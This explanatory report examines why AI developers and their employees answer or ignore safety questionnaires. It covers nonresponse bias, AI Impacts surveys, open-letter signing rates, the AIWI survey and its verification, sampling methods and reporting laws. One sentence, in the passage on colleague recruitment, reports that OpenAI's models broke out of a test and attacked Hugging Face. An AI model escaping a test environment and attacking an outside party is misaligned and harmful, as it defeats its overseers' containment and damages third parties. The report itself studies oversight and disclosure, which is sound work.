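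That history counts against the simplest explanation, that companies stay silent because they lack staff time. Large companies have policy and legal teams who can spend a week on a questionnaire, and small ones may not. Yet the two smaller companies answered the longest version, with 85 questions, while four larger ones did not. Alibaba Cloud, which belongs to one of China's largest technology groups, has never answered. Some of xAI's replies in 2024 came from its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who wrote in the first person. When asked about an internal audit team, he said he went to "various random meetings" to see what was happening. One willing person with permission to speak may therefore be enough to produce a response, though not necessarily an informative one.

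Time probably matters more for companies that have published little about safety. By Summer 2026, four of the five respondents had a published safety framework, the kind of policy that companies pledged in Seoul. Among the four silent companies, only xAI had one. A company with a framework can answer many questions by copying from it or linking to it, while a company without one has to decide its position, get managers to agree and then make it public for the first time.

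Legal caution would have a similar effect. The institute publishes the responses in full, so a careless sentence could be used against the company in a lawsuit or an investigation. Repeating something already public adds little risk, which may be why three companies sent only links in 2024. But OpenAI and Google both answered in 2026 even though both face lawsuits over deaths that families blame on chatbots, so caution may do more to make answers vague than to prevent them.

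Reputation gives strong companies a reason to answer and weak ones a reason not to. The last two editions fit that explanation, but the first two do not, because Anthropic had the top grade in both without answering. Z.ai is another exception, since it has kept answering despite poor grades. Companies may also care who is asking. Anthropic and Google DeepMind filed Hiroshima reports with the OECD in 2025 but did not answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire that summer. The OECD does not grade companies, while the institute ranks them publicly and campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. A company that does not answer the institute may therefore still accept scrutiny from others.

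Language could deter some companies outside the English-speaking world from responding, though Z.ai's record shows that a Chinese company can respond. Language may be more of a problem for the clarity of the answers. When asked how much risk it would tolerate, Zhipu replied in 2024 with "zero bottom line leakage" and a leakage rate of 0.02%. This apparently referred to content that breaks Chinese rules, but an English-speaking reader could easily misunderstand it.

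Regulation affects Chinese and American companies differently. Chinese developers already report to their government. Zhipu said in 2024 that it notified the authorities before large training runs, so a company that discloses nothing publicly may still disclose a lot to a regulator. DeepSeek may also have less freedom to speak, since the Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the company not to engage with the media without approval. In America and Europe, the leading companies have published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines have approached. California's law places heavier duties on developers with large revenues, so the biggest companies may be able to answer voluntary questionnaires with text they wrote to comply, while smaller ones have no such text to reuse.

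xAI fits none of these explanations neatly. It is American, has a published framework and had answered three times before, once when the questionnaire was more than twice as long. Neither the institute nor Axios reports why it stopped.

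## Which employees answer

In a staff survey, thousands of people decide separately whether to reply, and those who do may differ from their colleagues in how much they care about the subject, how senior they are or how much they have to lose. The most detailed evidence on who replies comes from surveys of AI researchers in general. Their organisers took names from published papers, so they could look up some of the people who didn't reply.

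### Interest in the topic

People who care about a subject are more likely to answer a survey about it, and people who find it foolish may refuse on principle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, turned down an early survey on when machines would reach roughly human-level intelligence. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote in a reply printed in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). He thought that even asking about imminent superintelligence showed a misunderstanding of the field's failures.

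The researchers worried that other sceptics had stayed away too. They picked 28 nonrespondents at random from two of their groups and urged them by personal email to answer, and three did. If the nonrespondents were mainly sceptics, these three should have given later dates than everyone else. Two gave dates earlier than both the mean and the median of their group, and the third gave a date earlier than the mean but later than the median. However, three answers are too few to settle the question, and the 25 people who still didn't answer may include the firmest sceptics.

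### AI Impacts' 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest attempt to check for this problem. Its forecasts are now mostly of historical interest, but its data on who answers are still useful. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. It had collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 1,607 failed, which left 18,459. Answers came from 2,778 people, a response rate of 15%, or about 13% of the original names.

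To avoid attracting only people with strong views, the team offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, sent at least four reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Recipients could easily have worked out more about the topic, since the emails linked to earlier surveys in the series and gave some of the authors' names and affiliations.

Afterwards, the researchers looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. Some groups had replied much less often than average:

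| Group | Likelihood of answering, relative to average | Implied response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Working in industry | 61% | 9% |
| Women | 66% | 10% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | 10% |
| Based in Asia | 84% | 13% |

The first row matters most for surveys of AI companies, although "industry" here covers every kind of company and the researchers did not separate out frontier developers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar pattern in an earlier survey, for which researchers contacted 2,652 authors from two major conferences in 2019. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had lower h-indexes, a measure that combines how much researchers publish and how often others cite them. In both surveys, industry staff and prominent researchers were less likely to answer, and a frontier developer employs many people who are both.

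Uneven participation doesn't necessarily change the results. Respondents from industry and from universities gave the same median probability, 5%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe, so adding more industry respondents with the same views wouldn't change that figure.

Region could matter a little more, because respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than the rest did. Suppose that 40% of the people invited were in Asia (an invented share). At 84% of the average response rate, they would make up about 34% of respondents, making the average forecast about eight months later. Rephrasing the question had a far bigger effect, moving the same forecast from 17 years away to 34.

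These checks cover only publicly available information. An engineer who ignores a survey may have the same employer, age and citation count as one who answers it, but hold different views. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the AI Impacts series, acknowledges this limit in its comparison of 406 respondents with 399 nonrespondents. The comparison could rule out a large bias from the characteristics measured, but not from others.

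Researchers can't look up a person's interest in AI risk, so Grace and colleagues asked respondents about it. Only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive, and 10.3% to the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Grace and colleagues conclude that people with an ideological stake in the subject can't have made up a large part of the sample.

That is somewhat reassuring, but there is no matching figure for nonrespondents. If only 2% of them had thought about it a great deal (again an invented number), such people would still have been nearly four times as common among respondents. Answers also varied with interest. People who had thought a lot about the risk of extinction gave it a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it.

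### The argument over 15%

Critics of the survey argued that nobody can rule out serious bias when 85% of the people contacted did not respond. They pointed out that several leading medical journals expect a response rate of at least 60%. They also suspected that respondents were younger, lower paid, and more familiar with AI Impacts' earlier work than nonrespondents. One critic added that computer scientists they knew seemed much less worried than the survey suggested.

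A member of the survey team replied that recipients had learned little about the topic in advance, and that an earlier attempt to pay $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate. In the 2023 pilot, however, far more people answered when offered $50 than when offered nothing. The same person asked why impressions from conversations should be less biased than the survey. The question is fair, because a professor's friends are also a sample, but smaller and not randomly drawn.

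The bias formula shows that each side was partly right. With 15% answering, *m* is 0.85, so a difference of 10 percentage points between respondents and everyone else produces an error of 8.5 points. With 60% answering, the same difference produces an error of 4 points. Raising the response rate from 15% to 60% would therefore have roughly halved the error from any given difference, but the rate alone doesn't show whether there is a difference.

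Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva reviewed 59 studies that had information about nonrespondents in 2008. They found that a survey's response rate only weakly predicted its bias, and that bias varied a good deal between questions in the same survey. The results of the AI Impacts survey should therefore be judged separately. Its estimates of extinction risk are more open to bias than most of its results, because people more interested in that subject gave higher estimates and may also have been more likely to take part. The critics were right that a 15% response rate leaves a lot of room for error, but the low rate is not evidence that the results are biased.

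A different survey of a similar size could have reached exactly the same people and still produced results that seem to support the critics. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that nearly 4,000 researchers described their concerns about AI, and most were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. The most common concern, malicious use, came up in 10.6% of answers. But a researcher who thinks first of criminals using AI may still put the chance of human extinction at 5% when asked for a number.

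### How recruitment shaped a workplace survey

AI Impacts had a list of the people it invited, but many staff surveys spread through mailing lists and personal contacts, so nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and no response rate can be calculated. One of these, *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025), reached a useful number of people inside a frontier developer. It surveyed people who work in AI between November 2023 and March 2024 and covered belonging, pay, misconduct and discrimination, but not AI safety. Of its 1,260 participants, 796 gave complete answers (63%, although the paper puts the completion rate at 73%), and 67 of those 796 worked at Google DeepMind.

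The organisers belonged to groups for underrepresented people in AI, such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI, and promoted the survey heavily through those groups' mailing lists. They also ran spin-the-wheel games at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and offered ten $100 gift cards to attract everyone else. Women gave 60.55% of the complete answers but make up about 22% of the field. Only 6.7% of respondents had 15 or more years' experience, while 64% were students or in their first few years of work. The organisers had expected the games and gift cards to attract people early in their careers.

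The researchers also wrote personally to leaders in the field, particularly at Apple, Google and Google DeepMind, and asked them to encourage their teams to take part. Only those three companies had 30 or more respondents, the paper's minimum for reporting an employer's results separately. Which companies have separate results therefore depends more on whom the researchers knew than on where AI staff work. Recruiting through managers may also affect the answers, since a manager willing to promote a survey about discrimination probably runs a better team than average. Google DeepMind's scores were slightly more favourable than other employers', but the difference was not statistically significant.

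Only 39 of the 796 respondents declined to name their employer. Abdulsalam and colleagues take this as a sign that people trusted the survey's anonymity, but it is evidence only about those who responded, because an employee who feared exposure could have closed the page.

In the survey, respondents who withheld their gender, race, sexual orientation or disability status reported better experiences at work than those who gave them. The paper suggests that many of them probably took part for the prizes and cared little about the subject. When employees leave such questions blank on a staff survey, lack of interest may therefore be as likely a reason as fear.

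### Fear, money and leaving

Fear keeps some people quiet, but it is hard to measure with a survey because frightened people avoid taking it. In the workplace pilot, the statement "I can report misconduct without fear of retaliation" drew some of the least favourable responses. The best recent evidence about frontier developers comes from news reporting. Later in 2026, after researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, The Irish Times carried a New York Times article based partly on interviews with about a dozen employees of AI companies. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee had written in a group chat. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, said people had long kept quiet in public for fear of seeming too alarmist.

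Staff who share a view in private may therefore leave it out of a survey, especially if they doubt it is anonymous. The employees who spoke to reporters are also self-selected, and Leahy is a campaigner, so the article is better evidence that such people exist than of how many there are.

Staff also have a financial reason for caution. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to sell shares to the public within a year, according to the same article. Employees who own shares could lose money from a damaging survey result just before the sale, even if nobody learned who had answered. This reason applies most to long-serving staff, who tend to have more shares and also know more about how a company's safety practices have changed.

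Contracts can discourage former employees from answering surveys. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would stop doing this and release former employees from the agreements. People who had signed had good reason to avoid a survey about the company's faults, and they may have remained wary after their release.

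A survey limited to current staff misses employees who have left. At Anthropic, it would have included Coxon one week and excluded him the next. If employees who are unhappy with safety keep leaving, each resignation makes the average answer among the remaining staff more favorable.

Coxon's resignation also prompted others to speak. Within days, safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI and an employee of Google DeepMind publicly called for a slowdown or warned that AI could kill everyone. The same questionnaire sent a week earlier might have drawn noticeably more guarded answers. A surveyor who wants to compare results from two years should therefore record what was in the news when each survey was open.

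Fear and resignations reduce the number of critics who answer a voluntary staff survey, while strong interest in safety increases it. Without outside evidence, no one can tell whether the survey makes a company look better or worse than it is.

### Counting signatures

Open letters seem an easier way to learn what staff think, because many people sign them and many of the names are public. On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day. It had 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Stan (2026), in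 *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the same total.

Dividing the number of signatories at each company by its headcount gives a signing rate, but published headcounts differ. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes figures that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn on the day of publication. Anthropic's registration filing put its staff at about 5,300 on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Mint's *AI boom?* cites a March Financial Times report that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year.

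| Employer | Signatures | Headcount used | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,300 (company filing, September) | 10.1% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 (LinkedIn, July) | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 4,500 (press report, March) | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 8,000 (planned for December) | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 (LinkedIn, July) | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (LinkedIn, July, apparently Google DeepMind only) | 1.9% |

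About 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, on either headcount. OpenAI's rate more than doubles depending on which headcount is used. The LinkedIn figure probably includes people who have left OpenAI or never worked there, because it would mean the company had passed its own year-end headcount target by July. Google's rate is the least reliable, because the signatures come from the whole company, including its cloud business, while the headcount seems to cover only Google DeepMind. The only comparison that holds for every headcount is that a larger share of staff signed at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

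Unlike a survey, a petition gives people no way to say no, so the 90% of Anthropic's staff who did not sign the statement did not necessarily disagree with it. Someone whose name is missing may never have seen the statement, may have agreed but disliked the wording, or may avoid petitions. By the next day, thezvi was reporting 1,224 signatories, 90 more than akrolsmir had found, so treating missing names as opposition would have been wrong for those 90 people. If half of the roughly 4,770 Anthropic employees who had not signed agreed with the statement (an invented share), support within the company would have been 55%.

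A signature is also an unclear "yes". The signatories asked for the means to slow AI development in future, not for a slowdown now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how far their views differed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Among the comments akrolsmir saved, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the pace of development was not yet dangerous, while David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. Coxon also signed, before he resigned, and counting signatures records all four as the same opinion.

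Differences between companies may also reflect how safe staff felt signing more than what they believed. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed, so employees there who signed were agreeing with their leaders. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported the statement. Even with this support, almost a quarter of signatories stayed anonymous. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement and may have had more contacts at some companies than at others.

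Senior people were also more visible in the letter than they are in surveys. Highly cited researchers were less likely than average to answer the AI Impacts survey, but thezvi notes that well-known staff signed the letter at a much higher rate than the workforce as a whole. Organisers have a strong reason to recruit well-known people because their names help a petition, whereas an anonymous survey counts a chief scientist's answer the same as anyone else's.

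The letter does show that at least 533 people who gave Anthropic as their employer were willing to support this request. To find out what share of staff agreed, a researcher would have to ask a random sample of them whether they agree or disagree with the same sentence. Even then, the result would describe opinions about government policy, not safety practices inside the companies.

### The claim that 82% kept quiet

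In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

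Under the standards of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for survey researchers, anyone publishing a survey should disclose who paid for it, who carried it out, which population it describes, how respondents were found, how many answered, the dates, the exact wording of the questions and any weighting. Disclosure lets readers judge how bad a sample might be, though it does not improve the sample. AI Impacts published its questions, an example of its invitation and its anonymised data, which is largely why outsiders could argue about its response rate in such detail.

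Movchan, the agency named as the survey's source, published the results on its own blog. An agency can gain publicity from a dramatic number, which is a reason to ask for the details but not to assume the number is wrong. The headline and key takeaways of Mousicos's article omit the number of respondents, where they came from and who counted as an AI worker.

The definition of "AI workers" matters most here, because it could mean people who train frontier models or anyone whose job involves an AI product. Suppose 1,000 people answered and 20 of them worked at frontier developers (both numbers are invented). The overall figure could be 82% whether all 20 had kept quiet or none had. AIWI avoids this problem by limiting its survey to employees of six named companies.

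The question asked about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern, but the article's headline and takeaways mention only safety. An engineer who once let an inflated sales claim pass would count towards the 82%, as would one who hid evidence that a model was dangerous. There is no separate figure for people who had a concern and raised it, and many of the 82% may have spoken up on other occasions.

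How people came to take the survey could bias the result in either direction. Someone who regrets staying silent may welcome an anonymous chance to say so, while someone still afraid of being blacklisted may not risk it. The sample may have leaned towards worried people, since 72% said they would support a pause on AI capabilities, while only 35% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. But the questions differ, and three years of rapid progress and security incidents could have changed many people's views.

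The reasons respondents gave are plausible. Leahy also thought that fear for their reputation had kept people quiet, although he meant fear of seeming too alarmist, not of blacklisting or lost equity. The survey is some evidence that such fears silence people in parts of the AI industry. Until Movchan's sample and its definition of an AI worker are clear, 82% is not a reliable estimate of the share of frontier developers' staff who have kept a safety concern to themselves.

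## Recruiting the people and companies that are missing

Surveyors who record from the start how they recruited respondents can at least say who had a chance to answer. Recruiting people who would otherwise not respond is harder, and most ways of doing it cost money or introduce new biases.

### Random invitations and quotas

Drawing names at random from a list gives everyone on it a known chance of selection and lets the surveyor calculate a response rate. There are only nine frontier developers, so the surveyor should invite them all. Random selection is more useful for sampling staff or a long list of small developers.

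The main drawback is the number of invitations needed. AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. About a tenth of the people invited replied, or 1,489 people, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. At that rate, getting 200 responses from Anthropic would require inviting 2,000 people, more than a third of its staff. Many would probably mistake an unexpected email about their employer's safety failures for phishing.

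A quota sets how many answers to collect from each kind of company, such as five large developers and five small ones. It guarantees that small developers appear in the results, though the surveyor has to spend extra time chasing them. The surveyor still fills the quota with whichever small developers are willing to answer, so the bias from volunteering remains.

A quota for small companies should also count only those already on the surveyor's list of developers. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 organisations that filed Hiroshima reports in 2025, of which 18 were large, three medium-sized and three micro-enterprises. The six smaller ones would have filled a quota of six, but one is a Korean preparatory school and none is a frontier developer.

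### Payment and trust

AI Impacts offered 2,778 respondents $50 each, which could have cost it about $139,000. Well-paid lab staff may not care about $50, and anyone who wants it has to say where to send it, which weakens anonymity. A surveyor can collect payment details on a separate form or let respondents choose a charity to receive the money instead.

Cash won't persuade a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars to join a survey, but information about its rivals might. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that only developers that contribute safety information should receive what other developers contribute. A survey could similarly send each participating company a confidential comparison with its rivals. The surveyor would have to keep some details from the public, or companies could read them without participating.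 The offer would also do little to attract a company that doesn't care how its practices compare.

The OECD offers publicity by displaying the names and logos of organisations that complete a Hiroshima report, though it says this is not an endorsement. OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants and identifies five audiences that shaped how companies approached their reports, including international bodies and policymakers. Publicity therefore brings in companies that want to impress those audiences, but it also gives them a reason to describe themselves too favourably in the report.

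Staff who distrust a researcher may trust an intermediary, such as a professional society or a whistleblowing charity, but the intermediary's contacts then determine who hears about the survey. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, used its own contacts to find current and former lab staff for filmed interviews. It recorded 22 interviews and had published 12 when SMARTmania described the project. Palisade acknowledges that safety teams are overrepresented among the interviewees and that the people who agreed were mostly those with something to say. Only one of the 12 people in the published interviews had worked at Anthropic.

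Several intermediaries with different outlooks are better than one. If each has its own survey link, the surveyor can compare answers from people recruited through a whistleblowing charity with answers from those recruited through an engineering society. Similar answers would suggest that the choice of intermediary made little difference.

### Shorter forms, translation and more informants

A shorter form takes less work to answer, but the surveyor learns less from it. In a large staff survey, everyone can answer a short set of core questions, and a random half can answer each extra block. In a survey of nine companies, only four or five would answer each block, so the surveyor has to decide which questions to drop instead.

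Translating a survey into Chinese means paying for checks as well as the translation. Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so respondents could answer a question about safety testing by describing data protection. A second translator should translate the Chinese version back into English without seeing the original, and someone who knows the Chinese industry should check the differences. A good translation won't help if a company has forbidden its staff to answer.

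A questionnaire completed by a company's policy team shows only what that team knows and is willing to say, so asking several people in different jobs gives a fuller picture. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with EU law, helps identify whom to ask. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies following the Code must say in their safety frameworks who is responsible for risk oversight (supervising risk management), risk ownership (managing the risks directly), risk support and monitoring (helping those managers), and risk assurance (checking their work).

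A surveyor could question one person in each role. If the manager says that testing finished before a model's release and the auditor says it finished afterwards, the surveyor has found a disagreement that a single official answer would have hidden. Questioning all four roles takes about four times as many interviews, and at a small developer one person may hold all of them. Colleagues could also easily work out who said what. The surveyor should decide beforehand how to record a company whose informants disagree, and still count it as one company.

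### AIWI's survey and proof of employment

AIWI opened its 2026 survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey asks what might worry staff, what stops them speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels exist for reporting them. The core section takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and its ethics board approved it.

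AIWI promises full anonymity but also needs to verify that its respondents work at these companies. The more information it collects to do this, the easier it becomes to identify a respondent.

Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. This should encourage nervous employees to take part, because they can leave out details that might expose them. But it doesn't help AIWI detect impostors, and each skipped question leaves less information for the other checks. If most respondents leave out their employer, AIWI also won't be able to tell whether a problem affects one company or all six.

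AIWI's survey has "verified entry points", which treat the way a person reaches the survey as a first sign of where they work. AIWI doesn't explain how these work, but one version could be a link shared only in a company's staff channel. That would keep out most outsiders, though an employee could forward the link. Anyone can also open the survey from a button on AIWI's public page, so those responses need other proof of where the person works. AIWI says it uses no cookies and doesn't track IP addresses, which makes it hard to detect someone answering more than once.

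The survey also includes "trivial" questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer. These questions should stop casual impostors, but a former employee or a well-informed journalist might pass, while a new recruit or a contractor might fail. As a hypothetical example, suppose 300 employees and 100 impostors respond, and 90% of the employees and 20% of the impostors pass. Impostors' share of the sample falls from 25% to 7%, but AIWI also loses 30 employees. If most of those employees work outside research, the sample becomes less representative.

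Finally, AIWI looks for inconsistent navigation while people fill in the form and removes conflicting answers afterwards. These checks can catch bots and careless respondents, but not someone who lies consistently, and they may remove honest answers from an employee whose company behaves inconsistently. AIWI should decide its rules for removing answers before it sees any, and publish the results with and without the removed answers.

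The monitoring also seems to contradict AIWI's promise of "no metadata collection", because the same page says it monitors metadata on survey completion. AIWI may mean only that it collects nothing that identifies a person, but an employee deciding whether to trust the survey could reasonably want that explained.

A cryptographic method called a blind signature partly solves this problem. An employee's software creates a random code and hides it inside a mathematical envelope. The surveyor checks the employee's work email address and signs the envelope without seeing the code. The employee then removes the envelope and submits the signed code with the answers. The surveyor can confirm that the signature is genuine but can't connect the code to the email address. Each employee gets one code, so nobody can answer twice. The surveyor still learns who asked for a code, and the employer may be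 able to read the email.

AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many people answered or how many the checks removed.

### Pursuing a random part of the silent group

In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed that surveyors send everyone a cheap questionnaire, draw a random sample of those who don't reply, and spend heavily on getting answers from that sample. This costs less than pursuing everyone who didn't reply, and the surveyor learns more about that group than by pursuing only the people who are easiest to get answers from.

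In a hypothetical example, a surveyor asks all 600 of a developer's staff whether they would feel safe reporting a concern. Of the 200 who answer, 70% say yes. The surveyor then picks 80 of the other 400 at random and follows up with them until all 80 have answered. Of these 80, 40% say yes.

| Invented case | Staff | Answers | Said yes | Staff per answer | Estimated yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
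| Answered at first | 200 | 200 | 140 | 1 | 140 |
| Silent at first | 400 | 80 | 32 | 5 | 160 |
| All | 600 | 280 | 172 | | 300 |

Each of the 80 represents five people who did not reply in the first round, so their 32 yes answers count as 160. Adding the 140 from the first round gives 300 out of 600, or 50%. The first round alone would have given 70%. Pooling the answers without this weighting would have given 172 out of 280, or 61%, because people who replied in the first round would have been overrepresented.

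The estimate has a margin of error of about six percentage points, which comes entirely from the random choice of whom to pursue among the 400. If follow-up costs $300 per answer in payments and staff time (another invented figure), the total is $24,000, compared with $120,000 for pursuing all 400.

The method works fully only if everyone in the follow-up sample answers. If 20 of the 80 still refused, the surveyor would know nothing about the 100 people they represent, a sixth of the workforce. Real follow-ups can have much lower response rates. When researchers emailed 28 nonrespondents to the survey that Hubert Dreyfus had refused to answer, only three replied.

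Following up with nonrespondents can also affect the answers they give. If a surveyor phones them, some will be more guarded with an interviewer than on an anonymous form, so part of the gap between 70% and 40% could come from the phone call. Calling a few early respondents as well would show how much their answers change by phone.

A surveyor can keep answers anonymous and still track who hasn't replied by asking people to return the questionnaire without a name and to send a separate note saying that they have replied. The surveyor can then cross names off the list without knowing which answers belong to whom. However, a frightened employee may send the note without answering the questionnaire, just to stop the reminders.

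### Recruitment through colleagues

Where no list of staff exists, staff can recruit one another. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn developed respondent-driven sampling in the 1990s to study groups such as people who inject drugs. The surveyor starts with a few members of the group and gives each a small number of coded invitations, perhaps three, to pass to other members. Those who take the survey get invitations to pass on too. The codes show who recruited whom, and the limit on invitations stops one popular person from filling the sample with friends.

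Well-connected people are more likely to receive an invitation, so the survey also asks how many eligible people each respondent knows. It then gives each answer a weight of one divided by that number:

estimate = (total weight of those who say yes) ÷ (total weight of everyone)

Suppose that 60 respondents know 20 eligible colleagues each, and 45 of them say yes. Another 40 know five each, and 10 of them say yes. The plain figure is 55%. The weights of the yeses add up to 45/20 + 10/5 = 4.25, and all the weights add up to 60/20 + 40/5 = 11, so the estimate is 39%. (These numbers are invented.)

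The calculation depends on people reporting their number of contacts accurately and inviting a random selection of them. Acquaintance must be mutual, and a chain of acquaintances must link everyone in the group. The group should be much larger than the sample, and the recruitment chains must be long enough that the choice of seeds no longer affects the estimate.

Most of these assumptions fit frontier developers poorly. If 95% of an employee's eligible contacts work at the same company, a chain of six random invitations has about a 74% chance of staying within that company. A survey that started with Anthropic employees would then mostly cover Anthropic. At a small developer, the chains would soon run out of new people to invite.

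The links between companies may connect people who already agree. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes staff from several labs discussing AI risks in encrypted chats and at private dinners. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face in July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss a response, and some staff formed a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Survey invitations spread through these circles would reach several companies quickly, but they would reach worried employees first. Weighting by number of contacts wouldn't correct this, because worried and unworried employees may know equally many colleagues.

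The coded invitations also create a record of who knows whom, which could be dangerous for people discussing their employer's faults. Respondent-driven sampling is therefore a poor way to estimate what share of lab staff hold a view. It can still help researchers find contractors and former staff who aren't on any list.

### The revised Hiroshima framework

OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* reports that organisations in the first Hiroshima round asked for drop-down answers and separate modules for different kinds of participant. Version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026, combines tick-boxes with written answers and directs model developers, application developers and companies that use AI to the questions most relevant to them. The OECD's deputy head, Yasushi Masaki, said the change should encourage small, medium-sized and micro-enterprises with fewer resources, as quoted in Alliancy's *Hiroshima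 AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*.

OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports between June and September 2026, up from 25 in all of 2025. More than 50 organisations had pledged to report, so at least 20 or so had not done so by the end of September, even if all 31 reports came from organisations that had pledged. The OECD had encouraged them to file by 1 September for its next review, but it will now include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

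The pledge list that the OECD (2026) published at the launch includes many French companies, such as Criteo, Sopra Steria and the Paris transport operator RATP. France was hosting that year's G7 meetings, so the list may reflect contacts with the organisers as much as concern for safety. It also includes Mistral, which didn't file in 2025 and didn't answer the Future of Life Institute in 2026.

Recruiting more small organisations won't necessarily add small frontier developers. The OECD (2026) says the revision extends the framework beyond large model developers to the wider range of companies that build or use AI. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, for purposes that include customer service and legal research, and that one of the 31 is a micro-enterprise. The micro-enterprise's practices matter to its customers, but they don't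 show how a small company trains a powerful model. Researchers should use the reports' information on each organisation's role to separate model developers from the rest.

The framework still has some barriers to participation. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to answer every question, renew their report each year and be based in an eligible jurisdiction, so companies based elsewhere can't take part even with a shorter form.

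### Compulsory answers

Governments can require answers, although most of the duties so far apply only to the largest developers or the most powerful models.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Reports on new models and serious incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
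| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A safety framework and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with safety duties only for the most advanced | Technical documents; for the most advanced models, also risk assessments and incident reports | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
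| EU Code of Practice | Companies that choose to sign | Detailed commitments that help to show compliance with the AI Act | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
| US Commerce Department's proposed rule | Developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters | Answers to a government survey every quarter | Never took effect |

The American proposal came closest to a compulsory survey of safety practices. The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed the rule that September, under an executive order from President Biden. The rule would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold SB 53 later adopted, and the department expected it to cover no more than 15 companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule, and the proposal appears to have gone no further.

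The EU has gone furthest in practice. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. News reports said that more than 30 companies received them, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes all their replies as being about safety and security. But Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* separates two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. In the other, it asked an unstated number of developers about safety, security and outside testing. The requests therefore shouldn't be cited as a safety survey of 30 companies.

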